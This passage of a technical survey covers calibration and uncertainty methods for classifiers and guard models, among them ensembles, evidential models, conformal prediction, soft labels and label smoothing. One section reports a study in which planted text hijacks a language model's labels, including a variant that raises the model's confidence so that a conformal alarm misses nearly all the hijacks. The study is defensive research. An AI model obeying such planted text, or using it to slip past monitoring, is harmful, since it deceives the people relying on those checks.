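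After a distribution shift, the rescaling formula still fits the old data. Suppose answers with a logit of 12 are right 95% of the time on the calibration data but 60% of the time on a new source. The old temperature of 4 still gives them a score of 0.95, while a score of 0.60 would require a temperature of about 30. Operators can check for this by labelling a sample from each new source and comparing the average rescaled score with the share of positives. If the two differ, refitting on the new labels corrects the probabilities. But if the scores no longer rank positives above negatives, refitting can't restore that ranking, as with the deepfake detectors.

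## Adding information the score does not hold

No formula can separate two inputs that have the same score, so an operator has to measure something else to tell them apart. The operator can run several models, measure how far the input lies from the training data, or train the classifier to output a second number alongside its score. Conformal prediction and Venn–Abers intervals add a statistical guarantee but no new information about the input.

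### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points or on different random samples of the data. Its score is the average of the members' scores, and the spread of those scores is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

If the five members of an ensemble each return either 0.999 or 0.001, their average can take only six values. It is 0.999 or 0.001 when all five agree, and about 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 or 0.20 when they disagree. Suppose the members agree on 940 of 1,000 inputs and are all wrong on 20 of these. A reviewer who checks the 60 disputed inputs will find none of the 20 shared errors, which have the same scores as the 920 correct answers.

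Saturated members also make it hard to tell ambiguity from ignorance. When they split four to one, the entropy measure classes 0.71 of the 0.72 bits of doubt as epistemic, but the message may be a borderline case that each network has learnt to push to one side or the other.

Averaging the members' logits as well ranks the inputs on which they all agree. But the mean logit alone can hide disagreement. Four members at 6.9 and one at −6.9 have a mean logit of 4.1, which corresponds to a score of 0.98. An operator can use the average score to find disputed inputs and the mean logit to rank the rest.

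Neither average reveals errors that all the members share. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses a way of splitting epistemic uncertainty into bias, the gap between the true probability and the members' central prediction, and variance, the members' scatter around that prediction. An ensemble measures only the variance. If the true probability is 0.5 and all five members return 0.999, the variance is zero and the whole error is bias. Networks trained on the same data are often wrong on the same inputs, as in Aldomà and colleagues' test.

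Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on. Each run then sends the input through a slightly different network, and the operator averages, for example, 20 runs. If dropout makes a logit of 12 vary between 8 and 16, every score stays above 0.9996, so the variation shows only in the logits. Asking a language model the same question repeatedly works on the same principle and also fails when the answers never vary.

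### Distance from the training data

A network's last layer computes the logit from a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers extract from the input. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar features. An operator can store the features of the training examples and measure how far each new input's features are from the nearest few. A large distance suggests that the training data contained few examples like the input, even if its score is extreme.

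According to Hoarau, these methods assign high epistemic uncertainty to inputs that are unlikely under every class, and high aleatoric uncertainty to inputs that fit more than one class. Their main weakness is that the epistemic score has no upper limit or lacks a theoretical basis, although it ranks inputs coherently. The operator therefore has to choose a cutoff from data, such as the distance that only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed.

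Distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar an input is, but a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The distance is also computed from the classifier's own features. If those features are nearly the same for an email with a planted instruction as for the email without it, the distance will be small and will not reveal the missed attack. Features from a separate, general-purpose model may keep differences that the classifier has learnt to discard.

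### Evidential models

An evidential model is a single network that returns two amounts of evidence, e₁ for the positive class and e₀ for the negative one. They work like counts of similar examples seen before. In the most common version, the score and the uncertainty are

p = (e₁ + 1) / (e₁ + e₀ + 2)

u = 2 / (e₁ + e₀ + 2)

| Evidence for "attack" | Evidence for "harmless" | Score p | Uncertainty u |
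|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An input with 100 units of evidence for each class and an input with no evidence both score 0.5, but their uncertainties are 0.01 and 1. The uncertainty can therefore be used to distinguish "fifty-fifty" from "don't know".

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to compute evidence. In the first, the network outputs the evidence directly, and nothing keeps it small for inputs unlike the training data. In the second, the model estimates how densely each class's training examples cluster around the input's features and multiplies this density by the number of examples in the class. Far from all the training data, the densities should approach zero, so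 the score should approach 0.5.

Shen and colleagues also calculated what many of these models would learn with unlimited data and perfect training. Suppose the true probability of an attack for some input is η. With the usual settings, the model's evidence is νη for "attack" and ν(1 − η) for "harmless", where ν is a constant that the developer sets through the strength of a penalty in the loss. The total evidence is always ν, so the uncertainty is always 2/(ν + 2). With ν = 10, it is 0.17 for every familiar input, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a billion. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as examples accumulate, so this number can't be measuring it.

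If the developer weakens the penalty, ν grows and the uncertainty goes to zero everywhere. This matches an earlier criticism that minimising an evidential loss makes the model put all its belief on a single probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, trace the problem to the losses, which do not reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the resulting uncertainties are relative, so u = 0.3 may indicate more doubt than u = 0.1, but neither value is meaningful on its own.

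A relative measure can still rank inputs usefully for review. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results, defends evidential learning as a heuristic for this reason. The paper uses a penalty and early stopping to keep the model from collapsing to a single probability. Shen and colleagues found that evidential models behave in practice like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and can do well at such tasks despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

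### Six algorithms on the same two-class data

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared most of these methods. They generated points on a plane from two overlapping classes with known formulas, so they could check every estimate against the true probability. They trained six algorithms on 250 to 10,000 points from each of two datasets, then tested their predictions far outside the training region.

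Four of the algorithms were neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a "conflictual" loss designed to make uncertainty shrink as data accumulate, an evidential model, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were Bayesian methods without a fixed number of parameters. A Gaussian process bases its prediction on how similar an input is to the training points, and a Dirichlet process mixture describes the data as a collection of clusters.

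| Algorithm | Probabilities on familiar inputs | Score far from the data | Uncertainty far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Fairly well calibrated | Close to 1 | Close to 0, with one exception |
| Ensemble, conflictual loss | Fairly well calibrated | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Fairly well calibrated | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Evidential model | Fairly well calibrated | Close to 1, or about 0.9 and noisy | Mostly close to 0 |
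| Gaussian process | Fairly well calibrated | About 0.5 | High |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Fairly well calibrated | About 0.5, drifting towards 1 with more data | High |

All six methods therefore gave sound class probabilities where they had data, but only the two Bayesian methods showed when an input was unfamiliar. The networks used the ReLU function, and Hein and colleagues had already proved that such networks tend to give extreme scores far from the data. Grefsrud and colleagues also tried many network sizes and training settings. The networks that gave less extreme scores on unfamiliar inputs had learnt the familiar ones badly. Replacing ReLU with another function sometimes raised the uncertainty without this drawback. The evidential model's average uncertainty on familiar inputs even rose with more training data.

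On one dataset, the Gaussian process's scores stayed too close to 0.5 in the sparse outer region, where the networks' extreme scores matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. The Gaussian process also failed a test in which the two classes were statistically identical. Its scores were correctly near 0.5, but its uncertainty fell almost to zero everywhere. Only the mixture model combined the right score with high uncertainty.

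Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three small artificial datasets. The two methods that worked are also hard to apply to inputs with many features, such as text or images, and often need slow simulations.

### Disagreement between different kinds of evidence

Members of an ensemble may agree too readily because they all learn from the same cues. One remedy is to give each part of the detector different information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (Farooq, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCERN, a deepfake detector with three such parts. The first uses general visual features of the face. The second checks whether facial attributes, such as a smile and the muscles that produce it, fit together. The third compares how the measurements depend on one another in real and in fake faces.

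Each of the three parts returns evidence for "real" and "fake", and an evidential formula combines their outputs. Training also pushes the overall uncertainty towards the measured disagreement between the parts. On two fakes where all three parts agreed, the uncertainty was 0.05 and 0.07. On two other fakes, one part stayed near the decision boundary while the visual part strongly favoured "fake", and the uncertainty was about 0.49.

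Farooq and colleagues trained DISCERN on one collection of videos and tested it on five others. On one of these, Celeb-DF-v2, they let DISCERN and a competing detector, GenD, each decline the 10% of cases it rated least certain. GenD based its ratings on ordinary confidence.

| | Area under ROC curve, all cases | After declining 10% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 95.72 | 97.94 | 2.22 |
| GenD, ordinary confidence | 95.12 | 95.81 | 0.69 |

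Declining 10% of cases removed about half of DISCERN's shortfall from a perfect 100, but only a seventh of GenD's. The two detectors started at almost the same level, so the difference mostly reflects how well each identified its own doubtful cases. The comparison does not show how much of that difference comes from the uncertainty measure, because the detectors differ in other ways too.

Farooq and colleagues also tested DISCERN by adding its components one at a time. The visual part alone, with ordinary confidence, gave wrong answers with a confidence above 0.9 in 2.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the full system. These step-by-step results need some caution because the paper's table and text are inconsistent. When the evidential output replaces the ordinary one, the area under the curve rises by half a point in the table but drops by 0.78 points in the text.

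### A threshold that depends on uncertainty

A second number is useful for more than declining cases. Arora, Merugu and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates to Improve Classifier Performance*, use it to move the decision threshold itself. They start from the observation that the same score can mean different things depending on how much data supports it. If a classifier has seen few examples like an input, the true share of positives among such inputs probably lies closer to the overall base rate than the score suggests. For data in which the training mix matches the mix in use, they derive the expected share of positives as

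(s + ξλ) / (1 + λ)

where s is the share of positives among similar training examples, ξ is the base rate, and λ is the strength of the prior belief in the base rate divided by the amount of evidence. Take s = 0.9 and a base rate of 0.25. With plenty of evidence (λ = 0.002) the expected share is 0.90, and with little (λ = 0.2) it is 0.79.

Arora and colleagues use a model that returns a score and an uncertainty in one pass. They divide labelled examples into three levels of uncertainty, and an algorithm picks a separate score threshold for each level. Together, the three thresholds catch as many positives as possible while keeping precision, the share of flagged inputs that are positive, above a required level. They tested the method on two large sets of online advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks, and on records of a rare customer action in online shopping.

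| Dataset | Required precision | Recall, score alone | Recall, score and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (advertisements) | 90% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Avazu (advertisements) | 70% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| E-Com (online shopping) | 70% | 17.6% | 22.3% |

The paper's reported gains of 25% to 40% are relative. In absolute terms, the method caught 0.5 to 4.7 more positives in every hundred, and on the shopping data the results varied by several points between training runs. On Criteo, one group of inputs with low uncertainty contained 91% positives, while another with higher scores but more uncertainty contained 87%. A threshold on the score alone accepted the 87% group and rejected the 91% group. When Arora and colleagues took the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout instead, the gains were inconsistent.

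A theorem of Hoarau's helps explain when a second number can improve decisions. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution of scores, the share of positives matches the average score. For example, if four members of a five-member ensemble vote "attack" and one votes against, 80% of the inputs with that split must be attacks. In such a model, the spread of the scores adds no information about the label beyond the average. The gains on the advertising data were therefore possible only because the scores were wrong by an amount that depended on the uncertainty. Even when the spread can't improve the decision, it may still show which cases more training data would help settle.

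### Conformal prediction with two labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a score. For a yes/no task, the set can be {0}, {1}, both labels or neither. The method guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) describes the standard version, split conformal prediction, in three steps.

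1. For each of n labelled calibration examples, compute the misfit, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. This is the cutoff.
3. For a new input, include every label whose misfit is at or below the cutoff.

Suppose there are 999 calibration examples, the classifier gets 20 of them wrong, and every score is 0.001 or 0.999. The misfit is 0.001 for the 979 right answers and 0.999 for the 20 errors. At 95% coverage the cutoff is the 950th smallest misfit, which is 0.001, so every prediction set contains only the label the classifier chose. At 99% the cutoff is the 990th, which is 0.999, so every set contains both labels. The coverage guarantee is met in both cases, but the user can't tell from the sets which answers are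 doubtful.

A graded detector with the same number of errors does better. Suppose 939 of its answers have a confidence of 0.95 and are all correct, while another 60 have a confidence of 0.70 and 20 of those are wrong.

| Coverage | Polarised detector | Graded detector |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | One label for every input | One label for every input |
| 99% | Both labels for every input | Both labels for the 60 doubtful inputs, one for the rest |

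*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) explains that when a classifier returns only a label, without a probability, the misfit used in conformal prediction can take just two values. The same is nearly true of a saturated classifier.

The method can also return an empty set when the cutoff is low and neither label fits. With a cutoff of 0.3, an input that scores 0.6 has misfits of 0.4 and 0.6, both too high. Dewolf interprets two labels as a sign of ambiguity, and a poor fit with every label as a sign that the input may be unusual. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), a study of classifiers in particle physics, reports both patterns on its hard cases: one model often returned two labels, and another more often returned none. A confident error on an unfamiliar input produces neither sign, because a score of 0.999 fits one label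 almost perfectly.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it can hide a higher error rate among the sets that rule out a label. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) shows that all the misses fall among these sets, because a set with both labels always contains the true one. If 40% of the sets hold both labels and the overall error rate is 5%, the error rate among the remaining 60% is 8.3%. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds the sets differently so that more of them hold a single label, but tied inputs still get the same set.

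### A separate guarantee for each class

Coverage can also be high on average but poor for a rare class. Suppose that 50 of the 999 calibration examples are attacks, and that the polarised detector misses 15 of them and flags 5 harmless inputs. With a 95% coverage target, its single-label sets contain the true label for 98% of all examples but for only 35 of the 50 attacks, or 70%.

Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian, sets each class's cutoff from that class's own examples. For attacks, 95% coverage requires the 49th smallest of the 50 misfits, which is 0.999, so every set includes "attack". For harmless inputs the cutoff stays at 0.001. Inputs that score 0.999 get the set {attack}, and the 959 of 999 inputs that score 0.001 get both labels. The coverage guarantee now holds for attacks, but an operator who reviews every input with both labels gains almost nothing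 from the detector.

Some users treat the interval between the two probabilities in Venn–Abers calibration, p₀ and p₁, as a measure of doubt. Suppose 500 calibration examples score 0.999 and 10 of them are negative. A new input with the same score gets p₀ = 490/501 ≈ 0.978 and p₁ = 491/501 ≈ 0.980. With only 20 such examples, one of them negative, the interval runs from 0.905 to 0.952. The width therefore reflects how many calibration examples lie near the score, and every input in a saturated peak gets the same interval.

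Manokhin and Grønhaug say the interval is guaranteed to contain the true probability if the calibration examples and the new input come from the same source. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a narrower guarantee, of calibration on average over inputs. An ambiguous message with a true probability of 0.5 that scores 0.999 still gets the interval from 0.978 to 0.980.

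### A conformal alarm under attack

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested how well a conformal threshold works when someone tampers with the input. They studied programs that act on labels a model assigns to texts. An attacker who controls part of a text can plant words that change its label, which is called a hijack in the paper. As a defence, an alarm sends the text to a person if the model's confidence is too low. They applied the split-conformal rule to clean texts to set the threshold so that about 5% of clean texts would trigger the alarm.

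The rule kept false alarms near the intended rate, flagging between 3.5% and 5.5% of clean news articles across the three language models tested. In a separate test, confidence was usually lower for hijacked answers than for clean ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 to 0.93. But the alarm missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks from a simple planted text, and still missed 22% to 45% when 10% false alarms were allowed.

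Most clean answers had very high confidence, so an alarm that lets 95% of them through can catch only the least confident answers. In the first run, the alarm's threshold was between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on the model, and it missed a hijacked answer with a confidence of 0.73. The threshold also depended on only about five of the 100 calibration texts. On one model, the share of missed hijacks ranged from 24% to 64% depending on which 100 texts Yao and colleagues drew.

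A second kind of planted text raised the model's confidence in the false label, and the alarm then missed 95% to 100% of the hijacks. The conformal guarantee covers only clean texts like those in the calibration set, so it does not limit how much an attacker can change the model's confidence on other texts.

Asking a second language model did not help against this attack, since it chose the attacker's label for 99% to 100% of the hijacked texts. Jev 1.14, a smaller model built only for making decisions, did so for 10% to 12%. When the alarm also went off if Jev disagreed, 22 of 192 hijacks passed on one language model and 23 of 193 on another. On the third, the two systems disagreed on 6% of clean texts, so the alarm could not meet the 5% limit. As with ensembles, adding a second model helped only when it had different weaknesses. The most effective defence separated the untrusted text from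 the instructions and did not use the confidence score. In the best arrangement, it cut the success rate of the second attack to between 1% and 3%.

### What each method costs

| Method | Preparation | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Train five networks | Five passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 runs | None, if the network already uses dropout | 20 passes |
| Feature distance | Store the training features | One pass and a search |
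| Evidential model | Train with a special loss | One pass |
| Split conformal prediction | Label a calibration set | One pass and a comparison |
| Venn–Abers interval | Label a calibration set | One pass and two fits |

Whether the extra computing time and memory matter depends on the size of the classifier. With Na's fast guard model, five passes one after another would take about a third of a second and 20 dropout runs about 1.4 seconds, both far less than one verdict from the reasoning guard. Feature distance mainly needs more memory, about 300 megabytes to store 768 32-bit numbers for each of 100,000 training examples. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes that Venn–Abers calibration is slow because it repeats the isotonic regression for every input. The result depends only on the score, so an operator can calculate it in advance for a grid of scores and look it up. According to Farooq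 and colleagues, DISCERN adds very little computing time to a single visual detector because its extra parts are small.

An operator with polarised scores who wants to save money by running an ensemble only on doubtful inputs needs another way to find those inputs. It should take little compute, since it has to run on every input, such as a distance measure or a small detector of a different kind. The inputs it flags can then go to the ensemble or a reviewer.

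## Training a classifier to give graded scores

Ensembles, distance measures and conformal sets all work with a classifier trained on labels of 0 and 1. A developer who can retrain the classifier can also change its training targets, loss or task.

### Annotator shares as targets

If seven out of ten annotators call a message harmful, the developer can train on their share, 0.7, instead of the majority label. For any share q, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the score p equals q, because the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − q, which is negative when p is below q and positive when it is above. Training on a target of 0.7 therefore lowers any logit above ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, whereas training on a label of 1 keeps raising the logit.

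Researchers call training targets between 0 and 1, such as 0.7, soft labels. Showing the classifier a message ten times, with seven labels of 1 and three of 0, has the same effect as showing it ten times with a label of 0.7. If p is the classifier's predicted probability, the slopes of the log loss with respect to the logit add up to 7(p − 1) + 3p = 10(p − 0.7) in both cases.

According to Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), Peterson and colleagues showed in 2019 that training image classifiers on soft labels from about 51 annotators per image makes them more robust and better calibrated. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that such gains are to be expected, because a classifier already outputs a distribution over the classes and the annotators' votes are the right distribution to match. Without such training, a model's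 scores can differ greatly from people's votes. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a language model with no training on the task rated 142,658 comments for toxicity. Where it returned 0.97, an average of 49% of people found the comment toxic.

In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested soft labels for content moderation on 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Each comment had severity ratings from five annotators, who all agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The model had two yes/no outputs, "worse than mild" and "severe". One version was trained on the majority label and another, otherwise identical, on the share of annotators whose ratings counted as yes for each output. A third was trained on majority labels softened by a fixed amount (label smoothing, described below). The table shows the Brier score, here the squared gap between the predicted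 shares and the annotators' actual shares. The last column shows the score after rescaling with a 12-parameter formula fitted to the shares in the training data.

| Training target | Brier score, raw | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Majority label with smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| Annotators' shares | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Soft labels halved the raw error, but rescaling the ordinary model did slightly better without any retraining. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.182 even when fitted only to majority labels. Once both models were rescaled, the one trained on soft labels had an error only 0.007 lower. Five votes are a small sample, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.069. On irony recognition, a yes/no task, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap between the raw score and the best possible one, and adding soft labels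 raised this to 67%.

Bisharat and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the model's graded scores was barely better than chance at identifying the comments people disagreed about, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.54. Low confidence was still useful for finding errors. If moderators took the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence, the model was right on 77.0% of the rest. Choosing the 30% by the annotators' true disagreement instead gave no higher accuracy.

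Kohli got a better result on disagreement, using 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 annotators each. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The model's uncertainty correlated with the annotators' disagreement at 0.643 with soft labels and 0.487 with majority labels. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from how they measured disagreement. In Kohli's data, disagreement estimated from three votes correlated at only 0.44 with disagreement among all 100 annotators, and ten votes raised this to 0.74. Bisharat and colleagues had five votes per comment, so even a good model would have looked worse in their test.

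### How many labels each item needs

Collecting five labels per comment costs five times as much as collecting one. Kohli measured what extra annotators add by training on labels from random subsets of them. One test used 990 conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people.

| Annotators per conversation | Mismatch with all annotators (KL divergence) | Correlation with their disagreement |
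|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.715 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.736 |
| 58 | 0.054 | 0.771 |

Three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in matching the average opinion, but only 62% of the improvement in identifying disputed conversations. Using 20 annotators instead of three would raise the number of labels from 2,970 to 19,800. A developer therefore needs only a few annotators per item to get accurate probabilities, but more to identify disputed cases and send them to a person. Kohli kept the number of conversations fixed, so the results don't show whether it is better to label 500 conversations 20 times each or 5,000 conversations twice each.

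Accurate probabilities may need only one label per item, if that label is one person's judgement and not a majority vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that temperature scaling fitted to one randomly chosen vote per item matched scaling fitted to every vote, while scaling fitted to majority votes understated how much people disagree. Bisharat and colleagues found that their rescaling formula worked as well with one label per comment as with five, with a Brier score of 0.146 either way.

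### Label smoothing

Label smoothing softens the targets without extra annotators. With strength α, a label of 1 in a yes/no task becomes 1 − α/2 and a label of 0 becomes α/2. At the common setting of α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and the best logits are ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.94. If a detector's scores clustered at 0.9999 and 0.0001 before smoothing, they will now cluster near 0.95 and 0.05. They no longer saturate, but they still form two peaks with an empty middle, because a borderline attack has the same target as an obvious one.

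Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analysed this clustering in linear classifiers. They studied losses of the form

(1 − α) · cross-entropy + α · f(z)

where f is a penalty that grows as the logit z moves away from 0. Label smoothing is one case. Ordinary cross-entropy has no best logit on separable data, but with the penalty there is a finite one, and training pulls the logits of all the examples towards it. In their simulations, the training examples clustered tightly around this value and new examples more loosely.

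The choice of penalty mostly affects the position of the cluster. With f(z) = z² and α = 0.1, the best logit is about 1.11, so the peaks would be at 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.95 and 0.05. For normally distributed data, Beck and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights does not depend on the penalty. In that case, a stronger penalty works much like a higher temperature, moving the peaks towards 0.5 without changing the order of the inputs.

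In Kohli's experiments on sentence pairs, a neural network showed the same limit. Smoothing at five strengths between 0.05 and 0.5 gave correlations with human disagreement of 0.446 to 0.489, little or no improvement on the 0.487 from majority labels without smoothing. At a strength of 0.5, the scores matched the annotators' votes better than soft labels did on the most disputed third of the pairs (a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167). But on the clearest third, the mismatch was more than twice that of soft labels (0.265 against 0.121), because smoothing had made the model less sure of everything.

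### Why smoothing can harm selective prediction

In larger networks, label smoothing can worsen the ranking of cases by confidence. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image models that differed only in the strength of smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models answered every case. When the models could decline doubtful cases, those trained with smoothing did worse than those trained without it, and stronger smoothing made them worse still. At an allowed error rate of 1% on ImageNet, every model trained with smoothing had to decline nearly all the images.

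The slope of the loss helps explain why. Suppose the classifier chooses a class that is correct with probability π and gives it a score p. With ordinary labels, the average slope with respect to the logit of that class is p − π. With smoothing in a yes/no task, it is

p − π + α(π − ½)

The extra term lowers the logit most when the answer is almost certainly right. At α = 0.1 it is 0.05 for π = 1 and 0.01 for π = 0.6. For π = 0.3 it is −0.02, so it raises the logit of a probably wrong answer. Smoothing doesn't change the order of the answers if the classifier fits the data perfectly. But if the classifier is overconfident about some wrong answers, smoothing lowers the logits of right answers more than the logits of those wrong answers, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

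Xia and colleagues recovered the lost performance by normalising the logits (dividing each input's logits by their overall size). This can't help a yes/no classifier with only one logit, since dividing that logit by its own size leaves only its sign. Their main experiments used many classes, so they don't show how much smoothing harms a typical detector. Still, it is worth checking whether a downloaded model was trained with smoothing. Xia and colleagues note that the practice is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention it.

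### Focal loss and early stopping

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the classifier already gets right. If p is the score of the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p

At γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has 1% of its usual loss, and one with p = 0.5 has 25%. The loss still has no minimum on separable data, but the logits grow more slowly. In the earlier one-feature example, the weight after a million units of training time would be about 5.3 instead of 13.8, and the score at x = 1 would be 0.995 instead of 0.999999.

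Focal loss also makes scores too cautious on inputs with mixed labels. At γ = 2, the loss is lowest at a score of about 0.69 for inputs that are positive 90% of the time, and at about 0.85 for inputs that are positive 99% of the time. This can offset a network's overconfidence. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* proposed focal loss for this purpose and reported well-calibrated image networks with no drop in accuracy. But the two errors cancel only by chance, so the developer still has to check the scores on labelled data and usually rescale them.

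Early stopping takes less work because it needs no new loss. The developer measures the loss on validation data after each pass through the training data and keeps the version with the lowest value. Kohli did this in runs of five epochs, and the model trained on majority labels was barely overconfident by Kohli's standard, with a fitted temperature of about 1.05. The short training and the network's earlier training on similar tasks probably contributed too. *Rethinking Early Stopping* recommends fitting a temperature at each check and comparing the losses after scaling. The developer then keeps the version with the most informative scores, even if its raw scores are too extreme, and corrects the scale afterwards.

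### A guard that compares two explanations of the text

Most guard models read a text and predict a verdict word. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reversed this in LLaDA-Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard built on a masked diffusion language model, a type of model that fills in hidden words using the visible ones on both sides. LLaDA-Guard hides part of the text and measures how well it can predict the missing words, once with the label "unsafe" in view and once with "safe". The difference is the logit:

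z = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on this logit and a second loss for predicting the hidden words under the correct label. The classifier therefore has to account for the whole text, so it is harder for it to rely on a few suspicious words. Lek and colleagues tested this by revealing prompts to several guard models a tenth at a time. The other guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more smoothly.

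The table shows four of the twelve guards that were compared with LLaDA-Guard on public safety benchmarks. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve are averages over six benchmarks. The ECE also includes a seventh benchmark of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

| Guard | ECE | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
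| WildGuard | 0.109 | 84.8 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.138 | 82.8 | 94.1 |

LLaDA-Guard also rarely gave wrong answers with a confidence above 90%, while Qwen3Guard did so substantially more often. Qwen3Guard still ranked the texts best, so it may be the better choice for an operator who can rescale its scores or choose a threshold on labelled data. LLaDA-Guard's calibration advantage did not hold on every benchmark. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, its ECE was 0.160, more than twice Llama Guard 3's 0.071.

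To isolate the effect of the scoring method, Lek and colleagues had LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict word directly. Its F1 fell by about four points on average and its ranking also got worse. They did not report calibration for this version, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lower ECE comes from the scoring method. By default, LLaDA-Guard hides three random samples of words for each label, so a verdict takes six scoring passes, compared with one for an ordinary guard.

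### A loss that penalises overconfidence

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, added a penalty for overconfidence to the training of a small guard with 600 million parameters. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a user's prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. For each version of a case, they compared the guard's confidence c with r, the average probability that it gave to the correct label on the other versions of the same case. The penalty is

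0.2 · max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If the guard is 0.99 confident about one version but gives the correct label an average probability of 0.70 on the others, the penalty is 0.2 · 0.24², or about 0.012. If it is too cautious by the same amount, the penalty is half as large, because an uncertain case can still go to a reviewer.

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks whose formats or rules were not in its training data. They chose a confidence threshold on familiar data that let the guard decide at least 80% of cases automatically, then used the same threshold on the new benchmarks.

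| Benchmark | ECE without / with penalty | Decided automatically without / with | F1 on those cases without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 0.264 / 0.079 | 34% / 73% | 87.5 / 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agents under stated rules) | 0.381 / 0.100 | 42% / 78% | 79.9 / 67.2 |
| DynaBench (conversations under stated rules) | 0.254 / 0.059 | 41% / 76% | 85.4 / 82.3 |

With the penalty, the guard decided about twice as many cases automatically. F1 on those cases was three points lower on DynaBench and about thirteen points lower on the other two benchmarks. Pham and colleagues count the higher coverage as the benefit, since the threshold stayed close to its intended effect on unfamiliar formats. An operator who particularly wants to avoid errors might prefer the guard without the penalty, which passed more of the unfamiliar cases to reviewers and did better on those it kept.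 The results don't show whether the penalty improved the ranking, because the two versions decided different numbers of cases automatically.

The penalty did have an advantage over temperature scaling. When fitted on familiar data, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.123 to 0.224 on the three benchmarks, consistent with the earlier evidence that a fixed temperature transfers poorly to new kinds of input.

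### Predicting an amount instead of a class

For some tasks, the middle of the scale is empty because the question has only two answers, as with the edited essays described earlier. EditLens, Thai and colleagues' detector of AI-written text, instead learns to predict how much a language model changed a human text. A separate model turns the original and edited versions into lists of numbers, and the distance between the lists determines the training target. A distance below 0.03 gives a target of 0, and one above 0.15 gives a target of 1. The target rises linearly between those limits, so a distance of 0.09 gives 0.5. These targets need no annotators, because a language model can produce any number of edited texts.

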